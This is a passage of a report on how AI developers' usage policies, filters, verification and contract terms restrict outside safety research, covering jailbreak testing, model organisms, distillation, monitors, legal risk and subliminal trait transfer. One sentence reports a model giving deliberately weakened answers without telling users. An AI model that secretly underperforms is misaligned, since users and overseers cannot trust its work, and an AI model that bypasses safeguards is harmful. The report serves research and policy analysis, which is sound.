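# How usage policies, safety filters and terms of service limit outside AI safety research

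## Who studies AI models from outside, and what stands between them and a model

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their AI models through chat applications and through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. They limit what customers may do with that access through measures such as contract terms, identity checks, training that makes a model decline certain requests, automated filters around the model, and account closures. Developers aim these measures at people who want help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud, but these measures also restrict people who study how dangerous the models are.

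Outside researchers study a developer's model but are not the developer's employees or contractors. Some work at universities, at nonprofits such as SecureBio, which writes tests of what models know about dangerous biology, or at government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Others are independent red-teamers, who attack a system to find its flaws, with or without the developer's consent. Developers invite a few institutes and nonprofits to test a model before its release. Most other researchers work with the production model, which is the version customers get, with its trained refusals and filters active.

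Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) makes the usual case for outside researchers. Developers praise the safety of their systems based on internal tests but do not release evaluations that others can repeat, so neither governments nor independent researchers can check the claim. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) noted some improvement for invited evaluators, but they still got inconsistent access and had days rather than weeks to do the work.

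### Four kinds of research that meet the limits

A study of a model's grammar or arithmetic is unlikely to trigger safeguards, but testing for dangerous capabilities may, because it measures how far a model could help somebody do serious harm. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published with the Center for AI Safety and which contains questions about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that laboratory work depends on reading ambiguous results and choosing the next step, which people learn more in lab meetings than from textbooks. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, scored 43.8%, according to the forum post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. Developers also use the test. The *Beam Model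 Technical Report* (2026) covers the 107 of the test's 279 questions that need no images.

A researcher who runs such a test on a production model may measure the filters instead of the model's capabilities. Charnock and colleagues note that guardrails can hide the full extent of those capabilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for reliable statistics. The remedy is a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, with the filters also turned off. Only the developer can supply this version of a closed model.

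Testing safeguards means trying to get past them. The tester writes jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to draw out what the developer trained the model to withhold, and records which ones work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) list many weaknesses that outsiders found in released systems through such testing, including prompts in less widely spoken languages and ways of removing a model's safety training by fine-tuning. They also found that most big developers' terms of service forbade much of this work. There are some sanctioned routes. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* mentions programmes that pay people to find flaws in its filters and an address for reporting jailbreaks.

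A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw, such as a habit of deceiving its users, so that they can study the flaw. They normally make one by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, in this case examples of the bad behaviour. The researchers therefore need examples of lies or sabotage. They often want a larger model to write them, and may then upload them to a developer's fine-tuning service.

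Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Commercial rivals do it to copy a capability cheaply, but safety researchers may do it to get a small open model that behaves like a large closed one and whose internals they can examine, or to produce training examples for a model organism.

### Why the work looks like misuse

A developer can see a user's text and account, but neither shows what the user intends. A question about rescuing a failed virus culture reads the same no matter who typed it. A jailbreak written for a conference paper can match one written for a crime word for word, and someone collecting a large number of outputs may be writing a thesis or building a competing product.

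This kind of work is dual-use, meaning it can serve both good and harmful ends. Anthropic gives two examples from medicine in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Scientists grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Anthropic adds that capable attackers know about this overlap and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. In 2026 it blocked several users whose activity looked close to bioweapons research, without knowing whether that was their aim, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which cites the New York Times.

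Anthropic accepts the burden on honest biologists because the possible harm is so large. It reports that its own assessments show Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026, could give a malicious actor capabilities not available elsewhere. Outsiders cannot easily check that assessment, but many accept the principle behind it. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* divides the prompts in its test of biology safeguards into three groups. SecureBio thinks models should refuse some prompts to everyone, refuse 149 dual-use prompts to the general public but answer them for verified researchers, and always answer 144 harmless prompts that lie near the line. On that view, the remaining disputes are over how a developer should recognise a researcher and how much harmless material it blocks along with the rest.

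Safeguard research also carries a security risk, because an evaluator who can fine-tune a model or probe its filters learns how to get round them. Charnock and colleagues accept that a leak of this knowledge would help attackers, but they think contracts and technical controls like those used in other industries could contain the risk. OpenAI's stated reason for restricting distillation is that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. There is also a commercial motive. Anthropic's developer documentation describes one of its filters as aimed at help with "competing AI models", which its commercial terms restrict. Such a rule may protect both safety and revenue, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it serves each.

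### One request on its way through

A biosecurity researcher who has put virology questions to several models might have a few hundred written answers to mark and want a production model, such as Fable 5, to score each one against a reference answer. This grading teaches nobody any new virology, but each request contains a laboratory problem with a virus, a proposed solution and an instruction to judge whether the solution is right. Someone trying to repair a real protocol might send nearly the same request.

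The first barrier is the contract. To open an account, a researcher must agree to the terms of service, the legal rules for customers, and through them to the usage policy, the developer's published rules on what its models may be used for. Longpre and colleagues note that a breach of the usage policy is also a breach of the terms. Marking a model's answers is probably allowed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars work to make biological agents more lethal or transmissible, which is quite different from marking answers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, permit "model evaluation and benchmarking" within limits but ban "unsolicited safety testing", without defining the difference. If the contract stops the researcher, she sees no message, but reads a clause, is unsure what it covers, and drops the project or asks a lawyer.

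Next, the developer may ask her to verify her identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a prompt that asks for a physical government ID and perhaps a live selfie, so far only for a few uses. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes similar checks for access to some models and features. Neither company accepts a student card or an employee badge. If OpenAI turns her down, she sees a notice and keeps the access she already had, but OpenAI gives no further details about individual decisions and does not override them manually.

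Once she sends the request, a misuse classifier checks it before the model produces anything. The classifier is a separate automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks, reroutes or flags those it scores as dangerous. Anthropic trains its biology classifier from a written set of rules and adds a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless content that it blocks anyway. A harmless request that the classifier treats as dangerous is a false positive, and how often these occur is disputed. The classifier checks everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a spreadsheet of virology questions can trigger it even if her own message is innocuous.

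What she then sees depends on how she connects. In chat, she sees a notice that the model has changed and a label naming the model that wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Sending a flagged request to a less capable model than the one the user chose is called a fallback. Flagged biology requests currently go to Claude Opus 5, and the conversation stays with that model unless she switches back. If she has turned automatic switching off, the conversation pauses, and she can edit the message or send it to another model herself.

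Through the API, a blocked request doesn't fall back to another model unless she sets that up. Her program instead receives an apparently successful but empty response, with the stop reason "refusal" and the category "bio", as Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* documents. Anthropic charges for the blocked request to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and does so in the three categories where it measures few false positives. If she does set up a fallback, Fable 5 may grade some of her answers and Opus 5 the rest, which makes her scores less consistent. The problem is worse when Fable 5 is the model being tested, because some of the results then come from Opus 5. AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, accounts for this by recording which model produced each response, as UK AISI's *Fallbacks* explains.

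When a researcher asks an OpenAI model about biology or cybersecurity, an extra safety check can delay the response or block it. According to OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, a notice about the check does not by itself mean that OpenAI has found a violation. A user in the forum thread *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?* quotes the on-screen message, which refers eligible researchers to Trusted Access. Trusted access is the general name for programmes that loosen some safeguards for users the developer has vetted. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* presents its version as a programme for organisations.

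If the request passes the classifier, the model may still decline it because of how the developer trained it, which is a refusal in the strict sense. In a chat window, this tends to be a short apology or an answer that covers less than the researcher asked for. A partial answer is harder to spot in a batch of several hundred. Her requests may seldom get this far. Wintermute et al. (2026) tested how AI agents handle biological research tasks and found that refusals came most often from the provider's filters, before the agent had begun to reason.

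In 2024 Longpre and colleagues complained that researchers could not tell whether a filter had caught the input, the model had abstained, or the interface had cut the answer short. The difference matters because a filter's block gives no information about what the model would have done. Anthropic's API now makes it easier to tell a filter's block from a model's refusal. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that both carry the same stop reason, but a category field identifies the classifier when one has fired.

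A classifier can also stop an answer while the model is writing it, leaving her with a grade and half a justification. Anthropic advises customers to discard these partial answers, and bills for them. If she is streaming the response and has set up a fallback, the second model continues from the partial text, so Fable 5 could begin a grade and Opus 5 could finish it.

Even if the model answers every message, the developer may review the traffic later, and the researcher won't see that review happen. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that a message can seem harmless alone but form part of a worrying pattern across conversations. Her project could look like such a pattern, since it consists of several hundred messages about growing and handling viruses, sent from one account over a few days.

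The last barrier is account enforcement, which consists of the warnings, limits, suspensions and bans that a developer applies to a customer's account. Anthropic reserves the right to use all of these for suspected violations, but states that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The researcher would see a notice, slower service or a failed login. Both companies take appeals. A ban affects more than the virology project, because she loses the account for everything else she used it for. Partly for this reason, Longpre and colleagues want a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith under stated rules.

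### Losing an assistant

In 2024, researchers needed accounts mostly to study the models themselves. In the marking example, the researcher instead wants Fable 5 to do a tedious part of her job, as a graduate student might have done.

Models now do much of this work. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'* describes how a user left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running overnight on a research task before a deadline and found that it had stopped with a biology warning. The user who quoted OpenAI's message reports the same block on debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. These are individual complaints on a company forum and don't show how common such blocks are, but the tasks they describe are ordinary research chores. AI safety researchers face a similar problem in their own field. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5, at its launch, gave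 deliberately weakened answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user.

A researcher who can no longer use a model as an assistant can switch to a weaker one or do the marking by hand, though the extra time this takes grows as the best models improve relative to the rest. There is no such workaround when the model is the object of study, because finding out what Fable 5 can do with a virology problem requires access to Fable 5.

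## What usage policies forbid researchers to do, and what a breach can lead to

Most clauses in a usage policy would not affect safety researchers, but a few would restrict their work if a developer applied them as written. OpenAI's policy, for example, lists "unsolicited safety testing" among its forbidden uses.

*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers train their models on human feedback partly to reduce outputs that would break their usage policies. As a result, the models often refuse requests for uses that the policies forbid.

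### The clauses compared

Besides the usage policy, individual ChatGPT users accept OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January. Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from 17 December 2024 and falls under general terms that took effect on 30 July (Google, 2026). Developers who build on Google's Gemini models also accept the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, and this report compares the April 2025 version. xAI's policy now carries the company name SpaceXSI.

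| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 20 Nov 2026; consumer terms 1 Jan 2026 | 12 Nov 2026 | 17 Dec 2024; general terms 30 July 2026; API terms April 2025 | Website version, late 2026 |
| Weapons | No development, procurement or use, conventional weapons included | No design, production or testing; no making pathogens or chemicals more dangerous | No clause naming weapons; no content that facilitates illegal acts or violent extremism | No developing biological, chemical or mass-destruction weapons |
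| Malware and cyberattack | No breach of "another's system" | No malicious code; no hunting for vulnerabilities without the owner's permission | No content that facilitates malware or phishing | No destroying property; no unauthorised actions on others' behalf |
| Bypassing safeguards | No circumvention; no "unsolicited safety testing" | No jailbreaking without prior authorisation | No jailbreaking outside Google's own testing programmes | No circumvention without official red-team status or written consent |
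| Reverse engineering and automated extraction | No attempt to discover a model's components; no automated extraction of outputs in consumer products | No scraping of outputs to train a model without authorisation | No attempt to extract or replicate models or underlying data | No access by unauthorised bots or scripts |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Written exception for authorised security research; otherwise by permission | Google "may make exceptions", including on scientific grounds | By consent |

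Some downloadable models come with licences that list no forbidden uses. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and the French company Mistral released Mistral Small 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence the same month. A researcher who runs either model on her own machine can attack its safeguards without breaching the licence, though the companies' hosted services have separate terms. Meta does attach a usage policy to its downloadable Llama models. The 2024 policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users to circumvent or remove safety measures, which, read literally, covers experiments that use fine-tuning to remove a model's refusals. But Meta can't respond to a breach by closing an account if the researcher runs the model on her own machine.

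### What a literal reading catches

The weapons clauses probably don't forbid grading virology answers, but they do forbid other dangerous-capability tests. In one kind, researchers ask the model to plan an attack, or to work out how to alter a pathogen so that a drug stops working, and record how far it gets. Anthropic forbids using Claude to plan how to deploy biological weapons or to make biological agents resistant to medical countermeasures, and its weapons section has no exception for plans that nobody will carry out.

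Google forbids generating content that facilitates illegal acts, so whether a researcher breaches the policy with this kind of test can depend on how Gemini responds. If Gemini refuses, she has generated nothing forbidden, but if it complies, the output that shows a safety flaw may also breach the policy.

The cyberattack clauses restrict researchers less. Safety researchers often set up a machine for a model to attack, or test whether a model will put a backdoor (a hidden way in) into code it writes. OpenAI's clause concerns other people's systems, so it does not seem to cover a researcher's own test machine. Anthropic bans creating malicious code, but adds that the section does not prohibit lawful security research on systems the researcher owns or operates, or has the owner's authorisation to study. Google's prohibited-use policy has no such exception for malware, so the backdoor study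 would need the policy's general exception.

Jailbreak studies inevitably fall under the clauses that forbid bypassing safeguards. Anthropic's clause may also cover most refusal tests, which send Claude a plain request for something dangerous to see whether it refuses. The clause's examples of bypassing a guardrail include "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", which could describe such a request. Google's general terms, according to a copy kept by ConductAtlas, ban "adversarial prompting" as well as jailbreaking, and a tester would struggle to tell an awkward question from an adversarial one.

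OpenAI's ban on unsolicited safety testing is even broader, because a safety test can be done without bypassing anything. Someone who measures how ChatGPT answers people in distress is testing its safety, presumably without an invitation. OpenAI's permission for model evaluation appears in the part of the policy about training other models, so it seems to exempt evaluation only from the training ban, not from the ban on unsolicited testing. OpenAI may mean to ban something narrower, such as unauthorised attacks on its servers. The wording of the ban on unsolicited testing was already in OpenAI's October 2025 policy.

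Reverse-engineering clauses apply to people who try to infer the internals of a closed model, for instance by estimating its size from its outputs. OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 count "model extraction or stealing attacks" as reverse engineering. OpenAI's usage policy also forbids bypassing safeguards to extract "protected reasoning". Models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, and safety researchers want to know whether those steps reflect how the model reached its answer. If the developer hides the steps, a researcher who extracts them could be in breach.

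The extraction clause in OpenAI's consumer terms would prohibit an audit that uses a script to send the same thousand questions to the ChatGPT app every week. The API allows scripts, but the app adds its own instructions and features, so an API test doesn't necessarily show what the public sees. The broadest ban, in an undated customer agreement in xAI's name, is on tools used to "benchmark any Services", which, read literally, includes tools that test arithmetic.

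### Who can grant an exception

Anthropic's exception for security research is the only one in the table that a researcher can use without asking for permission. It limits the prohibition, so she could cite it if Anthropic accused her of a breach. It doesn't turn off the filters, though. For that she has to apply to a verification programme, and Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* warns that the company may "review, narrow, or withdraw a grant". The exception doesn't help with jailbreaking Claude either, because Anthropic owns Claude and requires researchers to get its authorisation first.

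OpenAI grants exceptions to "specific partners" after considering who they are, what they propose and what safeguards they have. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This makes replication harder, because a second university that wants to check the result of a permitted study must request its own exception. The policy gives an example for national security and law enforcement, but no comparable one for academic work.

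Google says it "may" make exceptions based on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic considerations, or where public benefits outweigh the harm. This exception sounds the most generous, but it doesn't commit Google to granting anything, and the policy names no office to apply to. When Google added the language, its *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* described it as allowing for certain academic uses, among others, and stated that enforcement would not change. A researcher could cite the exception in an appeal but couldn't safely rely on it when planning a project.

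SpaceXSI requires anyone outside its official red team to get "official written consent". An earlier xAI version required the company's "official blessing". The new wording is slightly better for researchers because a university ethics board can keep a letter on file, but it is still entirely up to the company whether to write one.

### Losing the account and breaking the contract

The most likely penalty is losing access. OpenAI's consumer terms allow it to suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke the rules or that their use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone, even if no harm has occurred. Anthropic's new policy lists a warning among its possible responses, which ConductAtlas identifies as a change from the previous version, but Anthropic is not obliged to warn users before suspending them.

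Google may restrict a user's access to its AI products, their Google account, or both after repeated violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. For many academics, that account also holds their email and documents. Google sends notices of confirmed violations and accepts appeals. The later section on suspended accounts covers how often any of this happens to researchers.

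Anthropic's rules on evading a ban could also affect a banned researcher's colleagues. A banned user may not open a new account or use an existing one, and others may not give access to a person or entity that Anthropic has banned. A laboratory that shares its account with a banned co-author would risk losing its own access.

A breach is also grounds for a lawsuit or arbitration, the private process that OpenAI's terms require for most disputes. OpenAI can still ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, against "unauthorized use or abuse" of its services. An injunction might matter more than damages to a researcher who is about to publish a paper.

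How much a researcher could owe depends on which contract she accepted. Under the business agreement that OpenAI used from May 2025, neither side can normally claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but that protection does not apply when the customer breaches the list of restrictions, which includes reverse engineering and bypassing safety measures. A separate cap still limits total liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The cap does not cover gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and OpenAI could argue that a deliberate jailbreak is wilful. The customer must also cover claims that third parties bring over use that violates the agreement, and the cap does not apply to those either. ConductAtlas lists a newer version in force since 1 January 2026, so current customers may face different wording.

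These clauses would probably be less serious in a dispute over a jailbreak study than their wording suggests. OpenAI would have to show that the study caused a loss, and most such papers cause the developer some embarrassment and lead to a patch. University contract offices still have to review the clauses, and some public universities can't lawfully promise to cover another party's losses.

### The computer-crime argument

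The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US law against hacking. It penalises people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed the access they have, and it allows both criminal charges and lawsuits by companies. A researcher who breaks the terms of service might lose her authorisation, which would turn a breach of contract into a federal offence.

Courts have made it harder to argue that breaching terms of service violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had taken money to search a licence-plate database. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A year earlier, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal court in Washington, D.C. had concluded that academics who planned to create fake profiles on job sites to test for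 discrimination would not violate the CFAA just by breaking the sites' terms. A researcher with a paid account who types a jailbreak looks more like these people than like someone who breaks into a system, because she is allowed to send text to the model.

Some risk remains because the Supreme Court did not settle in *Van Buren* whether a contract can close off part of a system or whether that takes a technical barrier. A developer could also argue that its filter is such a barrier and that a jailbreak breaks through it. That argument seems weak after *Van Buren*, since the filter controls what the model writes and the researcher never enters a part of the computer closed to her.

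A researcher's legal risk grows once a developer has told her to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. A suspended researcher who opens a new account to finish her experiment would be in a similar position.

In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The policy covers people looking for security flaws, but it may not cover a study of an AI model's biased or dangerous answers. It also doesn't stop a company from suing researchers.

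### The 2024 copyright request

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress wrote it with copy protection in mind, but software is copyrighted too, so researchers feared the law might cover a model's safeguards. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which would add up quickly in a study with thousands of prompts.

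Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, petitioners asked for an exemption to let researchers bypass protections on generative AI systems to study bias. Supporters wanted it to cover other harmful outputs, and the Justice Department's computer-crime section wrote in favour of protecting such research.

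The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian followed her advice. The Register acknowledged that the research was important. Her main reason was that the harms researchers described came from the platforms' control over their own services, through terms and account suspensions, not from section 1201, so an exemption would not have solved the problem. She suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

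The refusal left researchers without the certainty they wanted. They can cite its reasoning in their defense if a developer ever brings a section 1201 claim over a jailbreak, but that reasoning does not bind a court. The next set of exemptions is due in October 2027.

### Feared lawsuits and actual ones

Researchers have documented lost accounts as a consequence of safety testing AI models. No developer is publicly known to have sued an outside researcher for such testing, and no outside researcher is publicly known to have been prosecuted for it.

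The nearest cases come from disputes outside AI safety research. When the New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI replied in a February 2024 filing that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products, using prompts that violated its terms. OpenAI was defending itself against a newspaper gathering evidence for a lawsuit, but the filing shows that a developer will describe prompting as hacking when that helps its case. In 2023 the social network X, now part of the same corporate group as xAI, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected posts for its reports on hate speech. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 and found that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The nonprofit still had to pay for its defence, the consequence a small research group would fear most.

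### Broad rules, selectively enforced

There is a decent case for writing the rules broadly. A developer can't foresee every misuse, and a detailed list would show attackers what it omits. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) linked its new cyber clauses to rapid advances in models that act on a user's behalf, which had made malware creation and abuse at scale possible. An automatic exemption for research would also attract people who falsely claim to be researchers. Broad rules let the developer act quickly against a suspicious account and leave obvious academics alone. The absence of known lawsuits suggests that developers have mostly used their legal powers with restraint.

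A company's restraint in enforcing its terms only reassures researchers who are willing to rely on it. An independent tester may accept the risk and send the prompt. A university's lawyers, ethics board or perhaps a funder may ask for proof that the project complies with the terms, and it is a poor answer to say that the company doesn't usually enforce them. The rules therefore deter careful institutions more than careless ones, and they hardly deter criminals. Discretion over enforcement also lets a company choose which critics keep their access, or at least leaves researchers wondering whether they will lose theirs over an unflattering result.

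Secrecy about enforcement used to make this worse. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now publish more about penalties, but researchers still can't look up how these companies have treated similar studies.

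Developers could make it clearer which research they allow without giving up much control. Anthropic's security exception already requires ownership or permission, as well as compliance with the law, and a university lawyer can check these conditions in advance. An equivalent for jailbreaking would be harder to write, because the developer owns the system and a successful attack may produce dangerous text. Defining "unsolicited safety testing" would be much easier, and researchers would then at least know which studies need OpenAI's permission.

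## Bans on training with model outputs

A researcher who pays for a model's answers usually owns them. OpenAI assigns its rights in the output to the customer, and Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* confirms that users own Claude's outputs. The researcher can publish the answers, but the developers' contracts restrict training another model on them.

### What counts as a competing model

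OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 bars customers from using output to develop models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The ban has two exceptions. Customers may fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service, and they may train models meant mainly to classify or organise data, as long as they don't distribute those models or sell them to third parties. OpenAI kept both exceptions in a 2026 version of the agreement for US government customers.

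OpenAI's consumer terms have a similar ban but no exception for classifiers, so a student who builds her dataset in a personal ChatGPT account has less freedom than one who uses the API. Google's API terms also forbid developing models that compete with the service.

Anthropic words its ban differently in different documents. Its commercial terms, as ConductAtlas recorded them in May 2026, forbid using Claude "to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic expressly approves. Its usage policy, according to ConductAtlas's summary, omits the word "competing" and requires prior authorisation for training other AI models on outputs. Anthropic's help page also requires written permission to "train or develop AI models". But users in an online discussion quoted a version of that page that allowed training on outputs for models that don't compete with Anthropic's. A cautious university lawyer would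 follow the broadest wording and ask for permission.

OpenAI's agreement doesn't define "compete". It mentions neither revenue nor purpose, so a free model from a university could arguably compete if people might use it in place of one of OpenAI's.

Suppose a university lab has a GPT model label 20,000 chat messages as threatening or harmless, then trains a small classifier on the labels. The exception applies if the classifier stays on the lab's machines, but not if the lab publishes the classifier's weights so that others can check its results. Publishing them might still comply with the terms, because a threat classifier may not compete with anything OpenAI offers. But OpenAI runs a moderation service that flags harmful text, and it probably wouldn't have written the exception if it thought classifiers could never compete.

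A monitor is a model that reads a larger AI system's activity and flags suspicious behavior. A monitor that only produces a suspicion score is a classifier, so the same reasoning applies to it as to other classifiers. It is less clear whether OpenAI's exception covers a monitor that also writes out its reasons, because the exception is for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data".

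A student model trained to imitate a larger one in general conversation is in the weakest position because it does what OpenAI's products do, though less well. OpenAI would be unlikely to lose a customer to a very small student, but once the weights are public, the lab that trained it can't stop a company from building on them. Anthropic's commercial terms also forbid supporting a third party's attempt to build a competing product. Publishing a research model probably doesn't count as "support", but the lab would be relying on its own interpretation of the terms.

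### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns from training material supplied by a teacher model. The simplest form is ordinary fine-tuning that uses only the teacher's text. A researcher sends prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and discards the bad ones, then trains the student to predict each remaining answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of q, the loss at that position is −log q. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss.

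The other form also uses the teacher's probabilities. Before a model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the student can learn to match all of them. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

Here p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose a teacher classifying an agent's action gives 0.7 to "safe", 0.2 to "unclear" and 0.1 to "dangerous", while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.7·ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. A student trained on a single text answer would most likely get only the word "safe", without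 the probabilities the teacher gave to each option.

With enough samples, training a student on the teacher's text is equivalent to training it on the teacher's probabilities. If the researcher puts the same question to the teacher many times, the average text loss approaches the KL divergence plus the teacher's entropy, which the student can't change. A developer that withholds probabilities therefore makes distillation more expensive but doesn't prevent it. The researcher has to send more requests, which makes her look more like a competitor copying the model.

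Any customer of a commercial API can technically distil a model from the text it returns, whatever the contract allows. Training a model to match the full probability distributions is mostly impossible, because APIs return few or no token probabilities. OpenAI has returned the probabilities of up to 20 likely tokens at each position for some models, out of vocabularies of 100,000 or more, while Anthropic's API has not offered them. Providers have a security reason to restrict this data. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used token probabilities and a setting for favouring chosen tokens to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. Researchers who need full distributions generally use open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines.

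### Hidden reasoning

Developers often hide the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, or show only a summary. Another model trained only on the final answers doesn't see how they were reached. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists written reasoning among the materials that recent distillation work uses to pass reasoning ability to smaller models. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a critique by a researcher who builds open models, assumes that written reasoning is unusually effective for this purpose. If so, developers have a good commercial reason to hide it.

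Hiding a closed model's reasoning also blocks safety work unrelated to copying the model. Training a monitor to detect bad intentions in a model's reasoning requires examples of that reasoning. An outside researcher can train one on an open model's reasoning but can't check whether it would work on a closed model's hidden reasoning.

A researcher could ask the model to explain a finished answer, but the explanation would be a new text and might differ from the model's original reasoning. The request also resembles a known extraction method. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a completed response, and Anthropic has built tools to detect such prompts.

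### What safety researchers train on outputs

Some safety projects besides model organisms also need a large model to write training examples. A team building a lie detector may need thousands of varied lies, each paired with an honest answer to the same question. The lies go into a training set, so the output clauses apply even if the team does not plan to build a chatbot.

Developers can also use model outputs to train monitors for AI agents. Having a large model read everything an agent does adds a lot to the cost of running it. A small monitor trained on the large model's judgments can read all of it more cheaply and escalate only the suspicious parts. Other groups can test or use that monitor only if the lab releases it, and releasing it takes it outside OpenAI's exception.

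The ban most directly affects research on how traits pass from a teacher model to a student model, because the experiments consist of training on outputs. The best-known example is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a model to love a certain animal, then had it continue lists of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. When the teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instructed to love owls, the share of the student's answers naming owls rose from about 12% to about 60%.

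In a second, more worrying version, the teacher was a model organism that had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while the comparison models gave almost none. A developer that screens training text for harmful content could miss such a transfer.

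Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the animal experiment with open models, using 10,000 lists per training set. In their standard setup, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before training and 50.4% after training in the most favourable setting. Removing the short standing instruction that had accompanied the training examples reduced the after-training figure to 12.9%.

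The researchers trained the model with LoRA, a low-compute method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Subliminal learning weakened when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They concluded that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA.

That conclusion may not hold for the GPT models in the original study. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of how its fine-tuning service trains a model, and Nief and colleagues say they concentrated on open models for this reason. An outsider can repeat the GPT experiment but can't find out whether the same by-product explains the result.

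Other results suggest the effect is more robust. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* cites work in which traits still transferred after the training text was paraphrased, and even when its content contradicted the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer succeeds mainly when teacher and student start from the same initial weights. Transfer would then be a small concern for a lab that trains an unrelated model on Claude's answers, and a larger one for a developer that trains a model on text from another version of the same model.

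*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely a Qwen model was to write each token with and without a trait. On average, five tokens in each example accounted for about 71% of the difference for a malicious trait and 67% for a love of owls. Researchers can't repeat this measurement through an API that returns only text, because it requires the probability of each token.

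Cloud and colleagues seem to have needed no special permission. They trained GPT models on OpenAI outputs through OpenAI's own service, which the second exception in the business agreement allows. They also used Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba releases under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Several of them were working with Anthropic, but they did not train Claude. A study that trained an open model on GPT outputs would fall outside the fine-tuning exception, and whether it was allowed would depend on what "compete" means.

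### The accusations of 2026

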